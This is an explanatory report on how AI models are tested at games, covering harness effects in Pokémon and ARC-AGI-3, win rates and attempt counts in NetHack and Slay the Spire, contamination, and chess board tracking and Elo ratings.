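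The organisers ran five frontier models in their own harness, in which one central agent keeps the overall plan and calls on helpers for battles, gym puzzles and reviewing its play. Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest, finishing the course in about 2 hours 24 minutes on average, around 1.8 times as long as an average person takes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also finished every time, but its runs took from 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes. Because every model used the same harness, these differences come from the models, though not only from their judgement. Gemini 3 Flash needed more actions than the larger Gemini 3 Pro but still finished sooner, because it replies faster and reply time counts towards the total.

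The organisers also kept the models the same and changed the harness. They gave three programming harnesses, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, tools for reading the game's state, pressing buttons and finding routes. These agents lost track of their progress. Their failure probably had more to do with memory and planning, since they could read the state and find routes. When called directly, without a harness, frontier models completed effectively 0% of the course.

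That last result is from 2025, and newer models need far less help. Claude Fable 5 has since finished *Pokémon FireRed* from screenshots alone, and OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol has too. But even a minimal harness like this usually keeps notes and summaries, so these models still had some help with memory.

Of the 22 teams with valid entries in the public contest, six finished the course. The winner, Heatz, took 40 minutes 13 seconds. Its developer had a language model split the course into small goals and write a program for each, then trained neural networks to imitate the programs and improve on them by trial and error. The language model was used before the race, and the much faster networks did most of the playing. The fastest entry controlled by a language model throughout took 1 hour 29 minutes. That entry read the walkable squares from the game's memory and used them to compute its routes.

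The fifth-placed entry, Deepest, shows how much a good harness can help a modest model. It used Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and smaller model than Gemini 3 Pro, and no map from the game's memory. Yet it finished in 2 hours 4 minutes, faster than the average for any of the newer models in the organisers' harness, and took only 649 steps against the winner's 1,608. Part of the reason was a guidebook for this stretch of the game, with advice on which creature to pick to beat the first gym leader and pictures of the buildings the model had to find.

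### Jev, the extreme case

Jev, the decision model that finished *Pokémon Red* in September 2026, had even more help. Besides the list of options and the coaching that Downing describes, it had a harness that read the state of the game from memory, computed the routes and supplied a guide to the story. The run took 37 hours 40 minutes and cost $1.65, whereas Claude Fable 5's run to the first badge of *FireRed* in qingze's test cost $65.40.

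When the developer had Jev choose single buttons instead, it could not leave the first town, so the harness was essential to the win. This doesn't prove that Jev contributed nothing, because a good player playing blind might also get stuck. A more informative test would keep the harness but replace Jev with a program that picks at random from the same list. Jev's choices would deserve little credit if the random program also reached the Hall of Fame, and a good deal if it lost every important battle.

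In *Jev Plays Pokémon Red*, the developer, Mathiesen, acknowledges that Jev depended on a guide for where to go next. He has a commercial reason to emphasise this, since his company, Frigade, sells software that guides people through other companies' apps, and the page advertises it.

### One model, two harnesses

The clearest measurement comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games, and the score depends partly on how many actions a system needs compared with a human baseline.

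ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses features that the model's developer built to manage long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter.

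The adapter keeps the model's private reasoning, the working it produces before it acts, available for the next move. When the record of the conversation gets too long, the adapter replaces it with a summary that preserves the gist of the early conversation, a process known as compaction. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness lacked these features. It threw away the private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

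The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, which control how much reasoning the model does before acting. When both runs use the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 percentage points (at "max") to more than 80 (at "low"). With reasoning set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter, well above its best score on the standard harness. Perhaps the extra reasoning at each move mostly served to reconstruct information that the standard harness had just discarded. The costs fit this explanation, since the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run cost $26,000.

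The adapter gave Astra no rules, maps or routes, so the model itself worked out how to play. Results for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, support this. When OpenAI gave it the same two features, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, still far below Astra's score with similar help. Most of the remaining difference is probably due to the model, although Astra was scored on games that ARC Prize does not publish.

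News coverage often compared scores from different harnesses. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the model's score as 99.9%, and many reports set it against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness, and admits that TNW had made the same comparison. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement over Sol but leaves much more room for the next model to improve.

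Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives figures for newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra:

| Model | Standard harness | With developer's features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Argon by about 20 points on the standard harness but by only 2.5 with the adapter, where both score close to the maximum. The standard harness is therefore better for telling these models apart, even if it understates what they can do in practice.

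A harness built by a third party can have an even larger effect. NVIDIA announced in August 2026 that its AVO system had raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) supports the lower figure, giving a verified score of 30.16%, and notes that there was time to test only one reasoning setting. The 100% reportedly covers only the public games, which developers can play and study beforehand, so the harness may not account for the whole difference.

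### When the harness changes the game

Some harnesses change the task as well as helping the player. GPT-6 Astra's run through the puzzle game *Portal* cost $571 and took 3,336 tool calls, which are requests to the harness for actions such as a move. The harness paused the game while the model thought. Pausing doesn't change the main problem in *Portal*, which is working out where to place a pair of linked doorways, but it removes the need to deal with moving platforms and gun turrets in real time, as a person must. The run is therefore good evidence that Astra can solve the puzzles, but no evidence that it can react quickly. Lumine 2, by contrast, finished *Cyberpunk 2077* while the game kept running.

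In its *World of Warcraft* run, the same model worked from game data instead of images. A human player has to spot an enemy on the screen and judge its distance, while a program that reads the server's data can look up the enemy's position. Astra still had to decide where to go and which enemies to fight.

### Should a test measure the model or the pair?

Some people think a harness should do as little as possible, because it can hide what a model cannot do. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* argues that Pokémon will be a good test only when models can manage it mostly without specialised tools. Hershey deliberately avoided over-engineering the Claude harness, though he thought it would be trivial to build a program that included Claude and was better at beating the game. ARC Prize wants a common harness so that it can compare companies' models on equal terms, and expects a future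 system with general intelligence to succeed with it.

The opposing view is that nobody uses a model without a harness, so the combination is the right thing to test. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and deploys them that way in ChatGPT, so a test that deletes the reasoning measures a product that nobody uses. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but the argument is sound. No harness is neutral, and even the standard one for ARC-AGI-3, which looks minimal, discards old messages under a rule that was a design choice and lowered some models' scores. People also keep their thoughts from one move to the next, so a model that can do the same has no unfair advantage over them.

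Both sides have a point, and the balance between them depends on the kind of help. Keeping a model's reasoning and summarising its history are useful in almost any long task, so a win with that help suggests that the model could do well elsewhere, whereas a guide to *Pokémon Red* is useful only in that game. One check is to run the harness unchanged on a different game. The adapter for ARC-AGI-3 passes easily because it contains nothing about the games, but Jev's guide and Deepest's pictures of buildings would be useless.

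Tools that the model makes for itself are harder to classify. In another ARC-AGI-3 test, Astra could run its own code, and for a maze game with guards it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. In a run of the dungeon game *NetHack*, a model wrote the whole harness. Such programs would count as help if a person had supplied them, but they are part of the model's performance because it wrote them during the test. ARC Prize notes, however, that the people in its own trials could not run code.

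ARC Prize now publishes both scores for each model it tests this way, and labels them with the harness used. Pokémon runs can rarely be compared like this, because a full game takes days or weeks and developers usually run it in only one harness.

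## Does one win show that a system can play?

One win shows that the system could win under the conditions of that run, but not how often it would win again or whether it could win a game it had never read about. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has results relevant to all three claims. It has beaten the dungeon game *NetHack* once, on its third attempt. In the card game *Slay the Spire*, it wins 98% of runs at the base difficulty but 17% at the hardest. It has also solved puzzle games that their makers keep hidden.

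To show that a system has won once, testers need only a recording and an honest count of attempts. To establish a win rate, they must fix the number of runs in advance and count every loss. To show that the system can win unfamiliar games, they also need reason to believe that its training data contained neither the games nor advice about them.

### One win in how many attempts?

The number of attempts matters because even a poor player wins eventually. Suppose a system wins each run with probability p, and one run has no effect on the next. It loses all of n runs with probability (1 − p)^n, so its chance of at least one win is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A player that wins 2% of its runs has a 64% chance of winning at least once in 50 attempts, and a 95% chance in 150. If the developer posts a video of the win and leaves out the losses, viewers can't tell this player from a good one.

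The same arithmetic applies when 50 hobbyists make one attempt each. Those who fail are less likely to write about it, so readers will overestimate the system even if the one who succeeds truthfully reports winning on the first attempt.

In *NetHack*, the player goes down through a randomly generated dungeon to fetch an amulet, then has to carry it back up and offer it to a god. Players call this ascending. Death is permanent. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, reports that Astra ascended on 21 September after 37,140 turns, and believes this to be the first recorded ascension by a language model. Astra played on a public server that kept its own log, so the result doesn't rest on Kenny's word. In January, Kenny had built a harness by hand and watched other models struggle with it. This time Astra wrote the harness, and Kenny didn't read the code. Astra could also consult the game's source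 code.

This report is more useful than most because it gives the number of attempts, but a first win on the third attempt is weak evidence about Astra's win rate. A player that wins 10% of its runs would get its first win on the third attempt about 8% of the time, and a player that wins 70% would do so about 6% of the time, so the result barely distinguishes between them. It is better evidence against a win rate of 2%, which would produce this result only about 2% of the time. Kenny adds that Astra nearly won on its first attempt, which suggests that the win was not a fluke.

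Astra played a Valkyrie, one of the easier roles. In *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) describe the earlier wins by programs and AI models, including Astra's, as narrow escapes that depended on lucky dungeons and beginner-friendly characters. Their company, Antithesis, sells software-testing tools, and they report that its search tool finds a way to win within five minutes on nearly 80% of seeds (the numbers from which the game generates its dungeons). That result is impressive, but it isn't a win rate in the usual sense, because a search can try many sequences of moves and keep the one that works, while an ordinary player gets one life. Ryan and colleagues also recall SWAGGINZZZ, a program whose 2019 win was genuine but poor evidence of skill, because it relied on predicting the game's random numbers.

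In *Minecraft*, unlike in *NetHack*, a player who dies comes back to life and can continue the run. The four Gemini 4 agents that beat the Ender Dragon in 27 hours died 605 times on the way. The win shows that the team could finish the game on the Easy setting, but the number of deaths is better evidence of how well it played.

Astra also played *Minecraft* in a 141-hour test and got further than any other AI system. According to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*, the model turned to farming after a Creeper, an exploding monster, blew it up. The episode is some evidence of how the model copes with a setback.

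Luck matters much less in a game that is the same every time. Astra won *Portal* in a single run, but the levels are fixed, so the model could probably repeat the win. According to the technology site Notebookcheck, the enthusiast who ran the test, known as CozyBlaze, supplied no walkthrough or scripted help. However, *Portal* came out in 2007, and walkthroughs of it are easy to find online. Fixed levels would make any guide the model remembered more useful.

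### How many runs does a win rate need?

*Slay the Spire* is a good game for measuring win rates because the cards drawn, the rewards and the enemies vary at random from run to run. In each run, the player climbs a tower, fights turn-based battles by playing cards, and adds new cards to the deck. A defeat ends the run. The sequel, *Slay the Spire 2*, came out in March 2026 and has eleven difficulty levels, from Ascension 0 to Ascension 10.

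*AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro play the sequel at Ascension 0, the easiest level. Its harness writes a fresh prompt for every decision, whereas many others add each new event to an ever longer transcript. The prompt can include facts about the cards, summaries of earlier runs, and strategic advice that applies to the situation. The paper compared five configurations over ten games each. The most basic one won 3 games, one with fuller instructions won 4, and the three that included strategic advice won 6 each.

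A 95% confidence interval shows how much ten games can establish. It is a range calculated by a method that captures the true win rate in about 95% of experiments. Cheng and colleagues use the Wilson formula, in which p̂ is the share of runs won, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

This gives a range of 31% to 83% for 6 wins in 10, and 11% to 60% for 3 in 10. The ranges overlap so much that the advice may not have helped. If it made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and call the result directional. It would take about 40 games per configuration to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true win rates of 30% and 60%.

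Losing streaks are just as easy to overinterpret. In the same harness, Qwen 3.6 27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro each won 0 of 5 games, both with and without the added advice and summaries. Two publicly available agents, also running on Gemini 3.1 Pro but with growing transcripts, won 0 of 5 each. The highest win rate that would still produce n straight losses 5% of the time is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 45% for 5 losses and about 13% for 21.

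The win counts don't show that the two public agents are worse than the basic configuration that won 3 in 10, since a 30% player loses five games in a row about one time in six. The average floor each reached is better evidence, at 17.6 and 5.6 for the public agents and 39.2 for the basic configuration. Their memory design may not be the cause, because one of them kept sending invalid actions and the agents also differed in how many actions they chose at a time.

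Cheng and colleagues also let their agent climb the difficulty levels, moving up after a win and trying again after a loss. It got as far as attempting Ascension 6 to 8 when it could update its memory between runs, and 2 to 4 when it could not. But a weak player with enough retries will also climb, just as a player who wins 2% of games will eventually win one. The researchers therefore treat the highest level reached separately from the win rate.

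Specialist programs give much tighter estimates because they can play many games quickly and cheaply. In *Amber Eye*, the pseudonymous developer 8e9f reports that an engine won 90 of 100 runs of the original *Slay the Spire*, playing one character, the Ironclad, at the top difficulty. The engine had trained on 13.8 million games over about a month on a desktop computer. *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (2026) tests neural networks that choose each move without looking ahead. They won 208 of 2,560 games at the sequel's hardest level, with the games split evenly among its five characters.

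| System | Game and difficulty | Wins | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, basic configuration | Sequel, easiest | 3 of 10 | 30% | 11–60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with strategic advice | Sequel, easiest | 6 of 10 | 60% | 31–83% |
| Amber Eye | Original, hardest, one character | 90 of 100 | 90% | 83–94% |
| Networks without look-ahead | Sequel, hardest | 208 of 2,560 | 8.1% | 7.1–9.2% |

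An interval accounts only for luck, so a change in conditions can move a win rate well outside it. Spire Mentor, a program that simulates thousands of possible continuations in each battle, reportedly won 14.0% of 2,500 games at the sequel's hardest level. When the zero-search team ran it on their own system, it won 8.8% of 2,000 games. Chance would almost never produce such a large gap over that many games, so the cause is probably a difference in setup, such as the search settings.

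The average also hides large differences between characters. Spire Mentor won 27.2% of its games with the Ironclad but only 5.6% with the Necrobinder. Difficulty matters even more, since *AlphaDefect* (2026) cites a win rate of 80.3% for the same program at Ascension 0. A win rate for this game therefore means very little without the difficulty and the characters played.

### SpireClimb

The most informative win rates for frontier models come from SpireClimb, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI published in October 2026. A model has to play the game as a person would, by clicking on the screen, for long stretches without help. This makes the test harder than one that supplies the game state as text, and more relevant to office work on a computer. AlphaDefect's survey of earlier work mentions a 2025 agent that also played the original game from screen images with a mouse and cleared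 13 floors at the base difficulty.

Models have improved quickly since then. In *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, Chen (2026) notes that frontier models could barely beat the game a few months earlier. The best now win more than 90% of runs at the base difficulty, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Astra wins 98%. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6.1 Sol wins 20% of runs and Astra 17%, while the other models tested win almost none.

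The hardest level is now the better test of these models, and Sol and Astra are clearly ahead of the others on it. Which of the two is better is less certain. Testers would need roughly 1,300 runs of each model for a gap of three percentage points to exceed the margin of error.

Epoch also tested models on the sequel, because the original is nearly a decade old and the models know a lot about it. Astra wins 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest difficulty, compared with 17% on the original, but the sequel's hardest difficulty is easier. Spire Mentor, a specialist, won 14.0% at that setting, so a general-purpose model that has to navigate the screen may now be the stronger player, although the two tests followed different protocols.

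The best human players are still well ahead. Mantell and Stewart estimate that they win 85% of runs at the original's hardest difficulty and about 95% at the sequel's. Ordinary players win far less often. The sequel's developer, Mega Crit, reported that the public won 16% of 240 million runs at the easiest level. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 6 of 10 runs at that level, and even the bottom of the interval for its win rate is above 16%. A writer could therefore describe AI as better or worse than humans at *Slay the Spire 2*, depending on which players and which difficulty they chose for the comparison.

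### How can testers limit contamination?

Contamination takes different forms in different games. In *Portal*, a model may remember the solution to a room. In *Slay the Spire* or *NetHack*, it can't remember the route, because the game generates a new one each time, but it may know which cards work well together or how to fight a particular monster. Good human players have this knowledge too, and using it isn't cheating. Ryan and colleagues describe reading *NetHack*'s source code as almost a rite of passage for its fans. But a win that draws on such knowledge is weaker evidence of how the system would handle a game it knows nothing about.

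Knowledge is also far from enough to win. BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment*, part of a benchmark of language models on games, scores progress from 0% at the start of the game to 100% for ascending. The best of the early models it lists, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 1.57% over five seeds. *NetHack* guides had been online for decades by then, so these models' training data probably included many of them. Kenny also observes that a model can explain a monster well and then fail to act on that knowledge. Such training data is therefore unlikely to be the main reason that Astra won and earlier models did not.

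Testers can reduce contamination by using a newly released game. The blog post *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* (2026) describes a $100 test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, run just after the game came out. The harness gave the models the game state as text, including descriptions of every effect. In four games with the Necrobinder, a new character, the models never beat the first boss. The Necrobinder has a skeletal companion who absorbs damage and strengthens one of the starting attacks. Neither model worked out that building up the companion helped with both defence and offence, although the descriptions explained how it worked.

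Opus 4.6 did noticeably better with the Ironclad, a character carried over from the original game, and got deep into the second of the three acts. There it met a new boss, a giant sandworm with a countdown and a card that delays the countdown. The game hinted that something would happen at zero, and Opus died after letting the countdown run out to see what it was.

The blogger concludes that the models play well when a situation resembles their training data and badly when it doesn't, but says newer models might disprove this within a year. The sandworm episode supports the conclusion, but the comparison between characters is weaker evidence than it seems. Spire Mentor, which simulates battles and uses no guides, also wins about five times as often with the Ironclad as with the Necrobinder, so part of the gap for Claude may be that the Necrobinder is harder to play.

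A game also becomes less novel as players write about it. Players had been writing about *Slay the Spire 2* for seven months when Epoch published its results, and much of the sequel resembles the original. Mantell and Stewart draw the suitably modest conclusion that the top models' scores on the original didn't come solely from prior knowledge.

Hidden games, such as the unpublished ones in ARC-AGI-3, avoid the problem of guides because nobody outside the test can write one. ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra turned what it saw into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. This is the best evidence so far that Astra can learn an unfamiliar game, but the puzzles are small compared with *NetHack* or *Slay the Spire*. Because the games are hidden, outsiders also can't inspect them to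 judge whether the test is fair. Developers can still train on the published games in the same style, so a hidden game may be new to a model but of a familiar kind.

Testers can also alter the rules of a familiar game, as some do with chess, so that memorised advice becomes wrong. In *Slay the Spire*, for example, a tester could swap the effects of several cards. It is hard to choose how much to change. Most of the old advice still works after a small change, but a large one effectively creates a new game, and the tester then has to find people to play it before there is any human standard of comparison.

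Obscure games are a compromise, because they have human players but few guides. Epoch AI chose the board game *Earthborne Rangers* for this reason. An experienced player needs two to four hours to play the part used in the test, and may need dozens of playthroughs to master the whole game. Astra was the first model whose average score exceeded the median human's, and frontier models now occasionally match the best players. However, the training data may still include the rules and some players' advice.

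Epoch's test also helps with this problem because each model plays the game repeatedly and can learn from its earlier attempts. In the first experiments, scores stayed roughly flat across playthroughs. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Contamination can explain a high score on the first playthrough, but it is a poor explanation for later improvement, because the model's training data doesn't change between playthroughs.

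## Can a language model play chess without seeing the board?

Language models can play chess from a list of moves alone, but the best of them make more illegal moves that way than when they are told where the pieces are. In a 2025 test, OpenAI's o3 chose a legal move 98.0% of the time when it received the position and 86.9% of the time when it received only the moves so far. Newer models play at roughly the level of a strong club player, but they earned their ratings in games where they received the position before every move.

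### What "blind" means for a model that reads text

Most chess tests for language models use no pictures, so whether a model is playing blind depends on what the text contains. If the text contains only the list of moves, the model has to work out the position, as a human blindfold player does. If it includes FEN (Forsyth-Edwards Notation), a single line that gives the whole position, the model only has to read that line.

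Take this short game, in which each side has moved three times:

```
1. e4 d5   2. exd5 Qxd5   3. Nc3 Qa5
```

Each number covers one move by White and one by Black. A letter and a digit name a square, a capital letter names a piece (N for knight, Q for queen), and a move without a capital letter belongs to a pawn. An "x" marks a capture. White's pawn takes Black's on d5, Black's queen takes that pawn, White's knight attacks the queen, and the queen retreats to a5. The board now looks like this, with White's pieces in capitals:

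```
8  r n b . k b n r
7  p p p . p p p p
6  . . . . . . . .
5  q . . . . . . .
4  . . . . . . . .
3  . . N . . . . .
2  P P P P . P P P
1  R . B Q K B N R
   a b c d e f g h
```

In FEN, the same position is:

```
rnb1kbnr/ppp1pppp/8/q7/8/2N5/PPPP1PPP/R1BQKBNR w KQkq - 2 4
```

FEN lists the rows from the top down and uses digits for runs of empty squares. The rest of the line records whose turn it is, who may still castle, and the move counts.

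If a model playing White loses track of the black queen's capture on d5, it may try to push the captured pawn with 4. d6, which is illegal. A model with the FEN can check the fifth row, "q7", which means a black queen followed by seven empty squares. The mistake is even easier to make in the notation that many tests use, which gives only a move's starting and ending squares. That notation records the queen's capture as "d8d5", which doesn't show that a piece was taken.

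Illegal moves reveal only some of these errors. With the same false belief, the model might play 4. Nf3, which is also legal on the real board, so the error would go unnoticed. A model can also make an illegal move without losing track of the position, by misreading a FEN or misapplying a rule. The best evidence therefore comes from testing the same model on the same positions with and without the board.

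Playing blind is also a different task for a model than for a person. A person hears each move once and has to remember it, while the full list of moves stays in the model's context window. The model's difficulty is replaying the moves correctly. A model that reasons in text can write out the board as it goes, which a human blindfold player is not allowed to do. If it could also run code, it could use a chess library to replay the moves, and the test would no longer measure board tracking.

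### How well models keep track of the pieces

A network trained to predict chess moves can learn to track the board without ever seeing it. In 2024 the researcher Adam Karvonen trained a small network only to continue written records of chess games. He found that probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, could then identify what stood on each square with 99.2% accuracy, or about one wrong square in every two positions. The result is weak evidence of how reliably a general-purpose model does the same, because this network was trained only on chess.

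*ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) tested general-purpose models. Some of its questions give a starting position in FEN and up to 15 further moves, counting each side's moves separately, and ask for the FEN of the resulting position. These questions are part of a category on basic rules, which also includes tasks such as listing legal moves. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 answered 97% of the questions in that category correctly. Its mistakes included misplacing a knight and inventing pieces.

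Wen and colleagues then added a plain list of the pieces and their squares to each question, and scores rose significantly. The FEN already contained that information, so models evidently had some trouble reading it. A model can still lose track of the board even when it is given the position in FEN.

*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) tested each model on the same 1,000 positions with and without the board. In its Blindfold mode, a model receives only the moves, in the form of a conversation with its opponent. These conversations averaged 47 turns. The table gives the share of moves that were legal when the models had no list of legal moves to choose from.

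| Model | With the position | Blindfold |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.0% | 86.9% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 90.7% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5% | 68.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.5% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.6% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.4% | 77.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64.5% | 78.5% |

The first four models reason at length before they answer, and all of them did worse blindfold. Liu and colleagues read some of the responses and found that DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao tried to rebuild the board move by move and struggled to do so, especially in conversations of more than 90 turns. o3 handled long games better than either.

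The other three models made slightly or considerably more legal moves without the board. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 mostly reacted to the last move, which the researchers describe as closer to guessing. This can produce legal moves because game records are common in training data and a move that often follows another is often legal, but it doesn't produce good chess. GPT-4.1 chose one of the three best moves 29.3% of the time when shown the position and 20.2% of the time blindfold, while o3 fell from 62.0% to 43.5%.

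Even o3's legal-move rate of 86.9% is too low to play full games reliably. If each move were an independent trial, a player with that rate would make 40 legal moves in a row in fewer than 1% of games. At 98.0%, it would do so in about 45%. These figures are rough because real errors cluster in difficult positions.

Some of the models also played full games. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the only entry in the rating table that played blindfold without a list of legal moves. It was rated 1588, while a program that picks legal moves at random was rated 1524, and the margins of error overlap. The other blindfold entries had the list, which reveals a lot about the position. For example, if the list includes no move from d5, the model can infer that it probably has no piece there.

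Other tests count illegal moves but don't measure board tracking separately. *ChessBench* (Claude.ai, 2026), Claude's summary of a leaderboard of the same name, describes a "coherence" score, which is the share of moves that are legal multiplied by the share of games with no illegal moves. GPT-5.4 leads with 0.915, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.810 and Claude Fable 5 with 0.764. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score means that at most 19% of its games included an illegal move.

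The summary concludes that language models fail to maintain an adequate model of the board. Its main evidence is that giving Claude Opus a list of legal moves raised the share of its moves that were legal from 8% to 73%. But with the list, the model no longer has to know where the pieces are or work out what the rules allow, so the result can't show which of these problems caused the errors, as the summary partly acknowledges. More than a quarter of the moves were illegal even with the list, which suggests that the model also had trouble following instructions.

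*LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) is roughly the opposite of a blindfold test. A model could ask for the current board and the legal moves at any time but received no record of earlier moves. Against an opponent that moved at random, models without a reasoning stage still lost 71.9% of their games through errors such as invalid replies, and reasoning models lost 24.4% that way. None of these losses required the model to forget anything, because it could look at the board again before every move.

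### What an Elo rating means

An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, from which anyone can compute the expected score between two players. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half and a loss as 0. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, A's expected score per game is:

E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5 per game. A player rated 2201 who meets one rated 2700 has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(499/400)), or about 0.05, which is about five points in a hundred games. Those points could come from five wins or ten draws, so the expected score is not the same as the chance of winning.

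The formula uses only the difference between the ratings, so a single rating has no fixed meaning. Adding 500 points to everyone on a list would change no prediction. Each list sets its scale using a reference, such as human tournament results or a few programs of known strength, so a rating from one list means little on another.

The same opponent can have very different ratings on two lists. Liu and colleagues rate the random player at 1524 and Maia-1100, a program that imitates amateur players, at 2220. ChessBenchLLM, a public leaderboard, rates the same kind of random player at 400 and Maia-1100 at 1628. The gap between the two players is 696 points on the first list and 1,228 on the second, so adding a constant can't convert one scale to the other.

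Human ratings have the same problem. The International Chess Federation, FIDE, rates tournament players, while the websites Lichess and Chess.com each rate their own users. A rating of 2178 in Lichess's slow games corresponds to about 2040 with FIDE, according to ChessBenchLLM's rough conversion, which is based on a survey of players. The calculation above therefore holds only if both ratings are on the same scale. If the 2201 is a Lichess rating and the 2700 is a FIDE rating, the expected score falls to between 2% and 3%.

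### Why Gemini 3.1 Pro is rated both 1149 and 2201

ChessBench rates Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1149, which its summary describes as the strength of a novice or casual player. The Princeton paper *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) rates the same model at 2201. If both ratings were on the same scale, a player rated 1149 would average about one point in 430 games against a player rated 2201.

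Tests can differ in what they show the model, how they treat illegal moves and how they anchor their ratings, and the published descriptions omit some of these details. Two more ratings of the same model help narrow down the explanation. Doroshenko (2026) lists the leaders of many benchmarks in the newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest*, and another issue by Doroshenko gives the model's rating on the LLM Chess leaderboard. In the table, the conditions listed for that leaderboard are those of the 2025 paper.

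| Test | What the model received | Illegal moves | Anchor | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton paper | FEN of the current and earlier positions | rule not stated | eight engine opponents, Lichess scale | 2201 |
| ChessBenchLLM, high reasoning | FEN, text board and list of moves | one retry, then loss of the game | programs with Lichess ratings | 2178 |
| LLM Chess | board and legal moves on request, no earlier moves | loss after three failed attempts | one engine, Chess.com scale | 1511 |
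| ChessBench | not stated | can lose the game | not stated | 1149 |

Illegal moves can explain only part of the gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro made one in at most 19% of its ChessBench games. If it lost all of those games and would otherwise have scored 50% against its opponents, the forfeits would lower its score to 40.5% and its rating by about 67 points. If its opponents were so weak that it would otherwise have scored 99%, the forfeits would lower its rating by about 555 points, which is still little more than half of the gap.

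Most of the remaining gap probably comes from how each benchmark anchors its ratings. Bhaskar and colleagues had each model play four games against each of eight engine opponents, rated from 1978 to 2865 on a scale tied to Lichess. ChessBenchLLM also uses Lichess ratings and gives the model the position, and its result differs by only 23 points. On LLM Chess, which bases its ratings on Chess.com games, the model is several hundred points lower. ChessBench may also have given its models less information, but its summary does not describe the prompt.

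The close agreement between the two highest ratings may be partly luck. The Princeton paper rates GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071, while ChessBenchLLM rates it at 1587 at the same reasoning setting. The number of games can't explain a gap that large. The ratings may differ because the Princeton prompt includes an instruction to analyze the position in detail before moving, while ChessBenchLLM's only requires a move. The summary's claim that the best language model plays like a novice therefore looks doubtful, but the 2201 figure is also uncertain.

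### Queen, a language model joined to a chess engine

The Princeton researchers' main interest was their own model, Queen, which they built to combine the strength of a chess engine with the ability to explain a move in English. Queen has about 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and they estimate that the frontier models they compared it with have about a thousand times as many.

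Queen consists of two existing networks and a bridge between them. The first network, from the Leela Chess Zero project, reads the FEN and represents each of the 64 squares. It plays at close to superhuman strength without looking ahead move by move, but it can't explain its moves. The second is SmolLM3-3B, a small language model with little or no chess training. The bridge gives the language model access to Leela's internal representation while it generates text. It connects layers at several depths because Leela's early layers may hold information that the last layer no longer has.

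The researchers first trained only the bridge, keeping both networks fixed. They wrote programs to generate questions about chess positions and check the answers. Early questions were about what stood on a square or which moves were legal. Later ones gave one to eight further moves and were about the resulting board. The model reached 99.97% accuracy on the simplest of these, such as where a piece would be, and 96.07% on those about legal moves or attacks on the future board. This suggests that a small model can learn to update a board almost perfectly over a few moves, at least when it starts from a known position.

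Next, the model learned to write explanations. GPT-5.6 Sol analysed 15,000 positions for about $650, and the researchers kept the 8,602 analyses whose recommended moves were legal and not mistakes. After training on these, the model wrote fluently, but its playing rating was only 1782.

The last stage repeated one cycle seven times:

1. The model explains a position and names three promising moves.
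2. It explains the position after each of those moves.
3. If one of these new explanations recommends a mistake, the process starts again from that position. Stockfish, a conventional engine, judges what counts as a mistake.
4. A separate language model combines the three explanations into one for the original position.
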